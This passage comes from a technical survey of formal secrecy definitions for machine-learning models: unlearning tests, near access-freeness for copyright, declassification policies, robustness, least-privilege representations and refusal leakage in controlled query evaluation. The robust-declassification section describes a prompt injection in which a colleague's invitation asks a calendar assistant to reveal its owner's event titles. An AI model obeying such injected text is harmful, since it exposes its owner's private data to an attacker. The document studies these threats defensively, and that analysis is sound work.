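A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient observer guesses correctly with probability more than ½ plus a negligible amount. The observer then can't learn anything about *F* from the unlearned model that it couldn't also learn from the retrained model.

All four methods that Brimhall and colleagues tested failed. The tests used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. One method trained the network to respond to the forget set, the pictures it was supposed to forget, like a network with random weights. Another reversed the updates from batches that contained any of these pictures, and a third shrank the weights most involved in recognizing them. The fourth, certified deep unlearning, comes with a formal guarantee of approximate unlearning.

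Observers could identify the unlearned model more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and more often when the set was larger. They were always right when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 pictures. One of their tests used membership inference. The first three methods mostly made the forgotten pictures look *less* like training data than they did with a network never trained on them. The secret-digit assistant can be identified in a similar way, because it avoids one digit. The other test measured how far each model's answers were from the original model's, and unlearned models tended to stay closer than retrained ones.

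When certified deep unlearning was used to forget 1,000 pictures, this second test was right every time at each noise level. That result is consistent with the method's formal guarantee, because the usual values of ε and δ are loose enough that an observer could tell the models apart.

Brimhall and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can achieve computational unlearning for a network whose training is random. The observer has the original model and knows the method, so it can run the method and check which of the two models matches the output. If no single outcome of retraining has a probability above *q*, the observer wins with probability at least 1 − *q*, which is close to 1 for an ordinary network. This result rules out several published methods, including some with formal guarantees.

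But an observer can win this way without learning anything about the forgotten data. Suppose a developer deletes *F* and retrains from scratch, always using the same published random numbers. The new model reveals nothing about *F*, because *F* had no influence on it. Yet the observer could repeat the training, get identical weights and win. The game excludes full retraining as an unlearning method because it takes too much computation, but the same could happen with a method that takes less. So although passing the game is strong evidence that a method removed the data, a method may fail only because the observer can recognize the models it produces.

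Brimhall and colleagues concede that their observer is very strong, but point out that a method secure against it would also be secure against weaker ones. This observer has the original model, which still contains everything that *F* taught it. That is possible in practice because people may have kept an old version, and Brimhall and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. The comparison can show which of the many records in the old model someone wanted to remove. The researchers suggest that if the observer does not have the original, a formal guarantee of approximate unlearning may be enough, provided the guarantee's bound is tight.

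Brimhall and colleagues also consider a developer who adds noise to every answer to make it differentially private, and who does nothing when asked to forget. This developer can pass the game only if ε and δ are negligible. Because the observer may choose the entire dataset as the forget set, the model must then be indistinguishable from one that has learned nothing, so it is useless. They note that this proof covers only noise added to answers and does not necessarily apply to differentially private training.

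A test that uses only the original forgotten records can also miss knowledge that the model retains about similar inputs. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned and retrained image classifiers on slightly altered copies of forgotten pictures. For over 7% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10, the unlearned model still recognized altered copies that a retrained model tended to get wrong, which they call residual knowledge. They prove that some disagreement on altered pictures is nearly unavoidable when the data has many dimensions. However, the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and similar models might agree on far more. Hsu and colleagues reduced residual knowledge by training the unlearned model not to recognize such copies.

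Research on language models often uses "unlearning" for things other than matching a retrained model, such as training a model to refuse, making certain phrases less likely, or replacing one fact with another. Yoon and colleagues object to this usage and argue that the confusion has affected the tests. TOFU, a common benchmark, compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers use it without the retrained model and check only whether the answers are wrong. Two other benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, do not use a retrained model. A model that refuses every question can score perfectly on such tests, even though a retrained model would probably still get some answers partly right.

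Such tests can also miss skills that a model gained from the forgotten data. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and must then remove them. The model might then fail the original problems but still be better at mathematics in general because it trained on the solutions. The retraining standard requires removing this improvement too, unless the model would have had it without the solutions.

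For some secrets, though, refusal may be closer to what the developer wants than matching a model that never had the secret. A developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to make a nerve agent usually has a rule about outputs and no exact list of records to remove. Training the model to refuse may satisfy that rule, at least for ordinary users, while leaving the information in the model.

### Near access-freeness and copyright

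To prove copying under US copyright law, an owner must show that the accused work is substantially similar to the original and that its maker had access to the original. In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed *near access-freeness*, which compares a model's answers with those of a model that had no access to the copyrighted work. Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) explains the definition and shows where it fails.

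For each copyrighted work *w*, choose a safe model *N*<sub>*w*</sub> trained without access to *w*. Write *M*(*r* | *p*) for the probability that the real model gives answer *r* to prompt *p*. The model is *k*-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and answer,

*M*(*r* | *p*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> · *N*<sub>*w*</sub>(*r* | *p*)

If the safe model would produce a particular page with probability 2<sup>−300</sup> and *k* is 10, the real model produces it with probability at most 2<sup>−290</sup>. This definition applies only to a finished model's answers, one prompt at a time, whereas differential privacy limits how training data affects the weights.

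A developer can therefore meet the definition without adding noise. The developer splits the data so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any prompt, each possible answer gets a weight equal to the smaller of its probabilities under the two models, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. At least one of the two models never saw a given work *w*, and that model serves as *N*<sub>*w*</sub>. Before rescaling, no answer has more weight than *N*<sub>*w*</sub> gives it, and the weights add up to 1 minus the total variation distance (TV) between the two models' answers. Rescaling divides each weight by that sum, so *k* for this prompt is at most −log₂(1 − TV), which is 1 if the distance is ½.

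Cohen proves that near access-free models can still let users copy their training data word for word. One reason is that the definition limits each answer but not a series of answers. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. A model that returns any bit of its training data on request satisfies the definition with *k* = 1, because it gives the correct bit with probability 1 and the coin gives it with probability ½. A user who asks for every bit recovers the whole dataset. A smaller *k* only slows the user down. The model can still give the correct bit slightly more than half the time, so the user can repeat each question and take the more common answer.

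A user can also extract a whole work with a single prompt. Copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves, so a user can freely describe them. Suppose the developer builds a near access-free model from two halves of the data, as above, but uses a training method that also stores a table matching a description of each work's ideas to its full text. When a user enters the description of *w*, the model trained on *w* returns it with probability 1. The other model gives *w* a tiny probability, as it does countless other texts. Only *w* has a positive probability under both models, so rescaling raises its probability to 1 and the combined model outputs the whole work. The method allows this because it guarantees only some value of *k* for each prompt, and here *k* is enormous.

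Both of Cohen's models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. But someone who has never seen the training data can copy it from such models, so meeting the definition does not prove that a model is safe.

Cohen's own definition covers everything a user produces after any number of prompts. It is named after *clean-room* design, in which engineers recreate a product from a description of what it does, without seeing the original. A user is β-blameless if, when working with a model trained without a given copyrighted work or anything derived from it, they have a probability of at most β of copying that work or any other work absent from the training data. This must hold whichever copyrighted work is left out. Training is (κ, β)-*clean* if every β-blameless user of the real model has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted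 work.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is *golden*, which means that at most one record derives from any copyrighted work. Removing a work then changes only one record, so it changes the probability of copying that work by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus δ. If the dataset gives access to *N* copyrighted works, adding up the risks gives

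κ = (e<sup>ε</sup>*N* + 1)β + *N*δ

For 20,000 works, ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a user needs a β of about 7 in 100 million to keep the risk at or below 1%. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. The formula is probably pessimistic, because it adds up the risk of copying each of the 20,000 works even if only a few cover the user's subject.

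The golden condition excludes the repeated secrets that weaken differential privacy. Cohen calls meeting it hopeless for the huge datasets used to train a language model from scratch, but feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of records, which is enough to adapt an existing model. The developer also has to recognize parodies, excerpts and other derived works, which is harder than finding duplicates.

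### When the comparison model reveals the secret too

All these definitions limit only what certain data adds, so they allow the real model to reveal anything that the comparison model can infer from other data. Differential privacy for single records would not have kept a model from identifying Paris from thousands of distances, because the model could probably have done so without any one of them. Even after perfect unlearning, a model can still infer whatever the retrained model can. Legal scholars whom Cohen cites make a related objection to near access-freeness, arguing that someone who copies a work can't excuse it by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

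Whether this matters depends on why X is secret. Differential privacy gives useful protection to a patient who worries about what their own record adds to a model. But a developer who wants to keep people from learning how to make a nerve agent is no better off if the model learned the method from many documents instead of one.

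## Declassification: stating what may be revealed

A password checker must reveal whether a guess is right, so it violates noninterference. A comparison model does not help, because a checker that never had the password could not check guesses. The designer has to state which facts about the secret the checker may reveal, and require that it reveal nothing else. Computer scientists call this deliberate release of information *declassification*.

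Even a simple policy can permit more than its author intended. Suppose a policy lets the password checker reveal whether any guess the user enters is correct. Someone with unlimited guesses can then find a four-digit PIN in about 5,000 tries on average. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that if a definition considers only what information can be released, this policy is equivalent to one that permits publishing the PIN, even though guessing takes the observer longer.

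### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. For example, a policy might let an assistant that holds its owner's calendar tell colleagues only whether the owner is free.

A policy about *what* specifies a function of the calendar that may be revealed, such as whether the owner is free at a given hour. In a test from *Capable but Careless* (2026), an owner asked Claude Opus 4.7 to give a colleague a list of the day's busy times. The model sent six blocks of time and left out the titles, which included an oncology appointment, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor. *CalBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that schedule meetings with each other, separately measures what the agents reveal about their busy times and about the reasons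 for them. But the times can reveal the reason, as Xu, Fan and colleagues point out in *MNC* (2026). For example, an owner who is away every third Monday and the two days after it may be having chemotherapy.

*Who* controls the release matters because a harmless permission can become harmful when an attacker chooses how to use it. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may record any four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can soon learn the whole number by asking for different ones each time. A colleague who can ask about any hour can likewise reconstruct the whole week, unless the owner chooses which hours to reveal.

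*Where* can mean a place in the code. For instance, the designer might let calendar information reach colleagues only through one lookup function that returns "free" or "busy". It can also mean the route information must take, so that it may pass from the calendar to the owner and from the owner to colleagues, but never directly from the calendar to colleagues.

A policy about *when* usually ties release to some other event. The assistant might answer only after the colleague has sent an invitation, just as a shop releases a software key only after payment. Sabelfeld and Sands also include definitions under which an observer could get the secret only after an infeasible amount of computation. They therefore count Laud's version of noninterference, which allows a program to publish a well-encrypted secret, as a policy about *when*.

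Askarov and Sabelfeld show in *Localized Delimited Release* that a policy covering only one of these dimensions can permit releases it should prevent. If the policy restricts only what is released, it would let a shop hand over a file before the customer pays, because the file is on the list of things the shop may release. If it restricts only where release happens, it would accept a password checker that publishes the password itself, as long as it does so at the approved line of code. Their definition covers both dimensions by letting a program release a listed item only once it has reached the instruction that declassifies it.

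### Delimited release

The best-known definition for the "what" dimension is delimited release, from Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The policy lists expressions *e*₁, …, *e*<sub>*n*</sub> whose values the program may reveal. A program *C* satisfies it if, for all starting stores σ₁ and σ₂,

σ₁ ≈ σ₂ and *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(σ₁) = *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(σ₂) for every *i* together imply *C*(σ₁) ≈ *C*(σ₂)

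For a language model with a secret in its context, the equivalent requirement is that, for every prompt *p*, every context *c* and every two secrets *x* and *x*′,

if *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = *e*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*′) for every *i*, then *M*(*p*, *c*[*x*]) = *M*(*p*, *c*[*x*′])

The expressions sort the possible secrets into groups, and the model must produce the same output distribution for every secret in a group. If the list is empty, there is only one group and the requirement is noninterference. If the list contains the secret itself, every secret has its own group and the model may reveal everything. For example, a policy might let an assistant reveal whether a secret digit is odd. An assistant that answers "odd" or "even" passes. The secret-digit assistant, which answers with any digit except its own, fails because 3 and 7 are both odd but produce different distributions.

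In the calendar example, all calendars in which the owner is busy on Thursday at three belong to one group. An assistant therefore violates the policy if it apologizes more warmly when the reason is a dentist's appointment than when it is a job interview, even if it mentions neither.

Sabelfeld and Myers designed the definition to rule out *laundering*, in which a program uses a permitted release to reveal something else. Suppose a payroll program may publish the average of the salaries *h*₁, …, *h*<sub>*n*</sub>. An attacker adds instructions that first overwrite every salary with Anna's, then lets the program publish the average as usual. With two employees, the results for two possible payrolls are:

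| Anna's salary | Ben's salary | Published by the original program | Published after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |

Both programs publish the average with the same instruction, so a reviewer who checks only that instruction would approve the attack. Delimited release rejects it because the two payrolls start with the same average and so must produce the same output, but under the attack their outputs differ.

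But an observer can combine permitted releases. Suppose a policy permits releasing both the average salary of all ten employees, which is 3,000, and the average of the nine besides Anna, which is 2,900. Anna must then earn 30,000 − 26,100 = 3,900, and delimited release lets the program print that figure. If users of a payroll assistant can ask for the average of any group, they can do this subtraction for anyone. The policy therefore has to fix the groups in advance.

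Repeated comparisons cause a similar problem. In another example from Sabelfeld and Myers, a shopping program may reveal whether the money in a customer's electronic wallet covers the price of an item. An attacker can find the exact amount by repeatedly changing the price, halving the step each time. Delimited release rejects a program that does this because the policy covers only the comparison with the original price. But an assistant that negotiates for a buyer might have a policy that lets a seller ask about any price. If the buyer's budget is a whole number below 1,024, the seller can find it with ten questions.

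The definition also puts no limit on the observer's computing power. Suppose a policy permits publishing a memo encrypted under a fixed key, and no two memos have the same ciphertext. Then only identical memos agree on the permitted expression, so the policy allows the program to publish the memo in plain text. Sabelfeld and Sands note the same problem for hashes of passwords. To permit the ciphertext and still protect the memo, a definition has to restrict the observer to efficient computation, as semantic security does.

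A delimited-release policy also cannot permit the release of either of two values while forbidding the release of both. Such a rule would suit a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Releasing either the ciphertext or the pad alone is harmless, but releasing both reveals the message.

An assistant that never answers satisfies every delimited-release policy, because the definition only limits what a system reveals. *Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) also specifies what a system must reveal. In one example, a sales system must show the last four digits of a credit card number. One faulty program prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order, so the output always includes the right digits but nobody learns them. Another hides the digits so that a reader would have to factor a large number to recover them. Chong therefore requires a simple method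 for reading the information from the output. Under this requirement and delimited release together, a calendar assistant would have to let colleagues easily find out whether its owner is free, without revealing anything else.

### Four principles for a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest four principles for checking whether a definition of declassification is sensible. In the programs below, *h* is secret and *l* is public.

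| Principle | Requirement | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Replacing code that declassifies nothing with equivalent code does not change whether the program is secure. | A definition allows *h* to leak only through a function *f*, and checks this by reading the code. If *f* returns its input unchanged, the definition accepts a program that outputs *f*(*h*) and rejects one that outputs *h*. |
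| Conservativity | For programs that declassify nothing, the definition is the same as noninterference. | A definition accepts only programs that pass an automatic check. The check rejects "if *h* > *h* then *l* := 0", which never does anything. |
| Monotonicity of release | Declassifying more never makes a secure program insecure. | A program sets *l* to 0 whatever *h* is. Askarov and Sabelfeld's definition accepts it, but rejects it if the program labels the 0 as declassified only when *h* is 1. |
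| Non-occlusion | A declassification does not hide other leaks. | A program copies *h* into *l*. Delimited release accepts it if an instruction to declassify *h* appears anywhere in the code, even in a branch that never runs. |

Sabelfeld and Sands do not require every definition to meet all four principles, but they treat a failure as a sign of a possible weakness. Delimited release fails the last principle because it takes its policy from labels in the program's code. A trained network has no such labels, so its developer would have to write the list of expressions separately, and delimited release would then meet all four principles. The definition depends only on the distribution of answers, and an empty list gives noninterference. Adding an expression can only split groups of secrets, which leaves fewer pairs to compare. A leak is acceptable only if it follows from the listed expressions,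 though a careless developer can still list one that is too broad.

### Robust declassification

A policy about what a system may release doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which permitted release happens. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic consider a program that publishes a secret *z* if a variable *x* is true. An attacker who can set *x* controls whether the program publishes anything, and one who can copy another secret into *z* controls what it publishes. Declassification is *robust* if an active attacker, who interferes with the system, learns no more than a passive one, who only watches.

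In the formal definition, the program has gaps that the attacker can fill with code. This code may not read secrets directly or change trusted data. Write *C*[*a*] for the program with attack *a* in the gaps. The program is robust if, for all attacks *a* and *a*′ and all stores σ₁ and σ₂,

*C*[*a*](σ₁) ≈ *C*[*a*](σ₂) implies *C*[*a*′](σ₁) ≈ *C*[*a*′](σ₂)

(This leaves aside programs that never finish.) If one attack cannot distinguish two secrets, then no other attack can either.

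Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, restate this with a simulator like those in semantic security. For every attacker who tampers with the system, there must be one who only watches and produces the same behavior, including everything the first attacker could leak. In their example program, *p* := *u* × *s*, *s* is secret, *p* is public, and the attacker can change *u*, which starts at 0. An attacker who only watches always sees 0, so cannot reproduce what happens when another attacker sets *u* to 1 and sees *s*. The program is therefore not robust.

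Robustness doesn't limit how much a program reveals. A program that always publishes the password is robust, because nobody can make it reveal more. So a designer would normally combine robustness with a limit such as delimited release.

Untrusted text in a prompt threatens robustness because a language model processes it together with its instructions and the secret, and any part of the context can affect the answer. Suppose a colleague's invitation contains the sentence "To avoid clashes, reply with the titles of this week's events." If the assistant complies, the colleague learns something they could not have learned by watching it answer ordinary requests. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, checks actions and information flows at the system's boundaries, but does not claim to keep untrusted data from redirecting an agent.

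Strict robustness would also forbid ordinary questions, because a colleague who asks about Thursday instead of Friday influences what the assistant reveals. Myers and colleagues address this with *endorsement*, in which the designer chooses to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Their definition, called qualified robustness, allows endorsed data to influence a release. The calendar's designer might endorse an hour entered in a fixed format, but not the rest of the colleague's message.

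Endorsement also has risks. In a sealed-bid auction described by Kanniwadi and Myers, Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can set his own to "Alice's bid plus one" and win by the smallest possible margin. If an AI assistant ran the auction and could see both bids, Bob might only have to write that phrase in his message. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) therefore bars systems from endorsing information that its supplier could not have seen.

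### Least-privilege learning

Researchers have proposed a similar policy for neural networks, under which a network should reveal the answer to its task and nothing else. In the usual setting, a user wants an online service to analyze a photo of a person. The user keeps the photo and sends a *representation*, the list of numbers that the first part of a network computes from the photo. The service should be able to tell from these numbers, for example, whether the person is smiling, but not the person's race or age.

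Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave this goal its first formal definition. Let *W* be the photo, *Y* its true label (here "smiling" or "not smiling") and *Z* the representation. Write *G*(X | *Y*) for the probability that the best possible observer guesses an attribute X correctly from the label alone, and *G*(X | *Z*, *Y*) for the probability when the observer has the representation too. The representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute X,

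*G*(X | *Z*, *Y*) ≤ 2<sup>γ</sup> · *G*(X | *Y*)

With γ = 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label. If the photo also determines the label, this is exactly delimited release with the label as the only permitted expression, because any two photos with the same label must give representations with the same distribution. Like delimited release, the policy does not protect anything that can be inferred from the permitted answer. In the face photos that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender, so even a service that learns only this label can guess gender slightly better.

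Stadler and colleagues measure utility in the same way, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the representation raises the probability of guessing the label. If half the people are smiling and the representation allows 90% accuracy, the utility is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. Their main theorem assumes that every photo has a positive probability of having each label, perhaps because annotators disagree about who is smiling. Any representation that satisfies the principle with parameter γ then has utility at most γ. In this example, γ must be at least 0.85, so for some attribute the representation raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of about 1.8 or more beyond what the label allows.

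The proof looks at the worst attribute. Normally, knowing the label helps an observer rule out some photos, which leaves the representation less to add. But if every photo could have any label, the label rules out none. Stadler and colleagues show that the largest factor for any attribute is then the same whether or not the observer already has the label. That factor is at least as large as the factor for guessing the label, which is the utility.

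The worst attribute may be one that nobody cares about. Suppose two photos are equally common, and annotators call the first "smiling" 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The service can tell from the representation which photo it is. Let attribute X be 10 if the annotator gave the less usual label for that photo, and otherwise a random whole number from 1 to 9. An observer who knows only the label finds all ten values equally likely and guesses right with probability 0.1. An observer who also knows the photo can tell whether the label is unusual, and guesses right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The representation doubles the chance of a correct guess, but X records only whether the annotator chose the less usual label and, if not, a random number.

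The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about labels. If annotators gave the unusual label only once in a million times, the chance of correctly guessing a similar attribute with a million values would still double, from one in a million to two in a million. If they never gave it, the label would be a function of the photo and the theorem would not apply. The user could then send just the label, which would be perfectly useful and reveal nothing beyond itself. Stadler and colleagues prove this too, but consider their assumption realistic for many tasks because labels are often subjective or contain errors.

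A developer can often avoid the assumption by choosing a different permitted output. If the policy permits releasing a particular model's prediction instead of the true label, the output is a function of the photo even when annotators disagree. Likewise, a calendar determines whether its owner is free at three. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful assistant that satisfies delimited release. But the user has to compute the permitted answer before sending anything, and services that accept representations do so because they run the rest of the network themselves.

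The experiments give more reason to worry about such services, because they involve ordinary attributes. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photos and trained networks to predict each of 12 attributes, such as smiling or wearing heavy makeup. An observer with labels for a fifth of the photos then tried to infer the other attributes from the last layer of each network. For every task, the observer's gain for at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility. A network trained to detect smiles, for example, also helped the observer guess whether a person was white.

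The researchers then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but another always leaked more than the network's utility. On census data, with a different hiding method, the gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes tested. These results show that several common training methods fail to limit representations to what their task requires, though a better method might succeed when the label is a function of the input.

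*No More, No Less* (2026) applies least privilege to language models in another way. An operator would run a single model at different privilege levels, each of which determines which of the model's internal computations are available. This limits what the model can do but doesn't specify what an observer may infer from its answers.

### When the secret is a topic

Delimited release requires every permitted expression to have a definite value for each possible secret, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two secrets give it the same value. "Free on Thursday at three" meets this requirement, but "general information about the merger" does not, because people may disagree about whether it includes the buyer's industry or the month of the announcement.

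A topic such as how to make a nerve agent is even harder to handle. As with any fixed fact, the developer would have to specify alternative worlds. Delimited release would also let the model state anything that follows from the ordinary chemistry the policy permits, which may include much of the method.

One solution is to restrict what the system can say. In the design by Xu, Fan and colleagues, an application's developer writes a finite set of possible messages for each purpose. For a scheduling request, these might be a full explanation, a redacted summary and a single free time slot. Of the messages that would let the recipient do the task, the system sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. The researchers do not assume that a model could find the best message among all possible sentences, so this approach suits scheduling much better than open-ended questions about chemistry.

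Another approach is to let a second language model interpret the policy. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares a proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if it is "semantically unrelated" to all of them. The policy is only as precise as that model's interpretation of "unrelated". Like Villa and colleagues' predicate, the model also judges one output at a time, so it cannot check a hyperproperty. If an attacker has influenced the proposed output, the output's wording may influence the second model too. In *Agent libOS*, such classifiers can block a release or refer it for further review, but they can't approve one.

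## When a refusal gives the secret away

A system that withholds certain answers has to give some other reply when a user asks for one. Usually it refuses, and the refusal itself can disclose the answer. Take the company assistant that must keep quiet about whether a merger is under way. When a journalist asks directly, it could follow any of four policies:

| Policy | Reply if there is a merger | Reply if there is no merger |
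|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | "Yes" | "No" |
| Refuse only if the truth would expose a merger | "I can't discuss that" | "No" |
| Always refuse | "I can't discuss that" | "I can't discuss that" |
| Always deny | "No" | "No" |

A journalist who knows that the assistant refuses only when there is a merger learns as much from a refusal as from a "yes". The total variation distance between the distributions of replies with and without a merger is 1, as it is for an assistant that tells the truth. Always refusing and always denying both satisfy noninterference for this question. But an assistant that always refuses can't deny a false rumor, and one that always denies lies whenever there is a merger.

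### Controlled query evaluation

Database researchers have studied this problem since at least 1983, when Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*. Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, credit them with introducing *controlled query evaluation*. An administrator lists the sensitive facts, and a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it, distorting any answer that would let the user infer a listed fact. Sicherman and colleagues studied censors that refuse to answer, and in 1995 Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied censors that lie.

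The censor keeps a log of what the user presumably knows, including all the answers so far. For each yes-or-no question, it checks whether a secret would follow from the log together with a "yes", and whether one would follow from the log together with a "no". Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, describe a safe rule for a censor that only refuses. They assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and how the censor works. If the database can answer every question, the rule is:

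| Which answer would expose a secret? | Reply if the truth is "yes" | Reply if the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only "yes" | Refuse | Refuse, though "no" is harmless |
| Only "no" | Refuse, though "yes" is harmless | Refuse |
| Neither | "Yes" | "No" |

In one example, a database holds the medical details of job applicants. An employer must not learn that an applicant has cancer, but may learn that an applicant does not. If the censor refused to answer only for applicants with cancer, each refusal would reveal the diagnosis. It therefore has to refuse for applicants without cancer too, even though the policy allows the employer to learn that they don't have it.

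A database with gaps can also reply "I don't know", which complicates the rule. Biskup and Weibert's censor can then answer "no" for applicants recorded as healthy, provided that it refuses both for those recorded as having cancer and for those about whom the database has no information. They prove that no safe censor of this kind can make fewer extra refusals. But their definition of safety, like nondeducibility, requires only that a database in which the secret is false could have produced the same replies, however unlikely that database is. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 985 are recorded as healthy, 10 are recorded as having cancer, and 5 have no recorded status. The censor refuses for 15 people, so a refusal raises the probability that an applicant has a recorded cancer from 1% to 67%. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* adopts a stricter standard, full deniability, which aims to keep users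 from learning anything about the sensitive data.

### When lying works and when it runs out

Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* compares policies by what the administrator protects, whether the user knows what is protected, and whether the censor refuses, lies or does both. The administrator may protect both answers to a question or only one, as with a cancer diagnosis.

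A user who doesn't know which facts are secret can't tell whether a refusal hides a "yes" or a "no", so the censor need not refuse in harmless cases. Biskup (2000) argues in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* that refusal is then better than lying because it can give more useful answers while keeping the same secrets. This condition rarely holds for a chatbot, because developers publish their rules and an observer can find out what a model refuses by trying questions.

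A censor that lies doesn't need extra refusals. If it denies every cancer diagnosis, a user who knows this learns nothing from a denial, and one who doesn't know it believes the denial. But the lies have to be consistent with everything else the user knows. Suppose a personnel database must hide who is about to be dismissed, and Anna and Ben both are. A user asks whether at least one of the two will be dismissed. "Yes" identifies neither, so the censor tells the truth. The user then asks about Anna. "Yes" exposes Anna, and "no", combined with the first answer, exposes Ben. Claiming not to know would help only if the user believed that a personnel database might lack this information.

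*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls this a "hopeless situation", in which every answer leads to a harmful inference. One solution is to protect more than the listed secrets. The censor would have to deny from the start that either person is being dismissed, although admitting that one of them is would have identified nobody. That fails if the user already knows that one of the two is being dismissed. The other solution is to let the censor refuse once it has no harmless answer left. It must then refuse whatever the truth is, or the refusal would again be informative.

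Refusal has the advantage that every answer the system does give is true. Biskup and Weibert give the example of hospitals, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

### Simulatable auditing

Some databases answer questions only about groups, such as the sum or the largest of several values. An *auditor* refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would let the user work out an individual's value. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of them, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the answer would have been harmless, because any of the three could be the 7. The answer would determine an individual value only if it were 5, which would mean all three numbers are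 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

Questions about maximums alone can cause this problem. Suppose the highest salary among Anna, Ben and Carla is 9,000, and the auditor has told the user so. The user now asks for the higher of Anna's and Ben's salaries. If that is also 9,000, the user can't tell which of them earns it, so the auditor answers. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that Carla earns 9,000, so the auditor refuses. But the user can reason the same way and conclude from the refusal that Carla earns 9,000.

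*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to prevent this. An auditor is *simulatable* if someone without the data could make the same decisions using only the questions and answers so far. Such an auditor can't base a refusal on the true answer, but it can refuse whenever *any* data consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer reveal someone's value. Carla might be the only one of the three who earns 9,000, so this auditor always refuses the question about Anna and Ben, even when the answer would have been harmless.

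The auditor can still answer some related questions. If the user asks for the highest salary among the original three employees and one new employee, the auditor refuses, because any answer above 9,000 would be the new employee's salary. If the question adds two new employees instead, the auditor can answer, because a salary above 9,000 could belong to either of them.

The simulator here resembles the one in semantic security. It lacks the data but can predict every refusal. For any two secrets *x* and *x*′ that are consistent with the history of questions and answers,

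Pr[refuse | history, *x*] = Pr[refuse | history, *x*′]

If the user can work out from the log and the list of secrets whether the system will refuse, a refusal tells them nothing more about the secret. This condition covers only refusals. A system that answers every question meets it, so the auditor still has to check that the answers are safe. Biskup and Weibert's censor for databases without gaps meets the condition, but their censor for databases with gaps does not, because it refuses for some applicants and answers "no" for others in the same situation.

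A refusal can also reveal a secret later, when the user combines it with another answer. In another of Nissim's examples, each value lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may narrow any value down to a range of width 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. The user concludes that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, since otherwise the sum would have been safe to reveal. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values and is told 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The auditor allowed the second question because it ignored what its refusal had revealed.

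*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes calculating everything each refusal reveals and taking it into account when handling later questions. An auditor that did this would have refused the second question too. But this doesn't help when a single refusal reveals a salary, because the auditor accounts for the leak only after it has happened.

### Refusing by topic

A language model can apply the same idea by deciding whether to refuse based on a question's topic, regardless of the true answer. *Glomarization FAQ (2023)*, an online essay, gives a personal version of this rule, which is to refuse any question if you would want to hide one of its possible answers were it true. Without such a rule, someone who denies every crime they did not commit but refuses to discuss the one they did effectively confesses to it. The term "glomarization" comes from the name of a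 ship that the CIA wanted to keep secret.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule of this type. The assistant should decline requests for private information about people, even if that information is available online. In one example, it gives the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal number. The refusal depends on the kind of number requested, so it reveals nothing about the number itself. However, an exception for public figures allows information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, and this could let refusals reveal the answer. "No, the mayor has never had treatment for addiction" is unlikely to harm anyone, but "yes" might. If the assistant judged each true answer by its likely harm, it might answer when the truth was "no" and refuse when it was "yes", so a refusal would suggest that the mayor had been treated.

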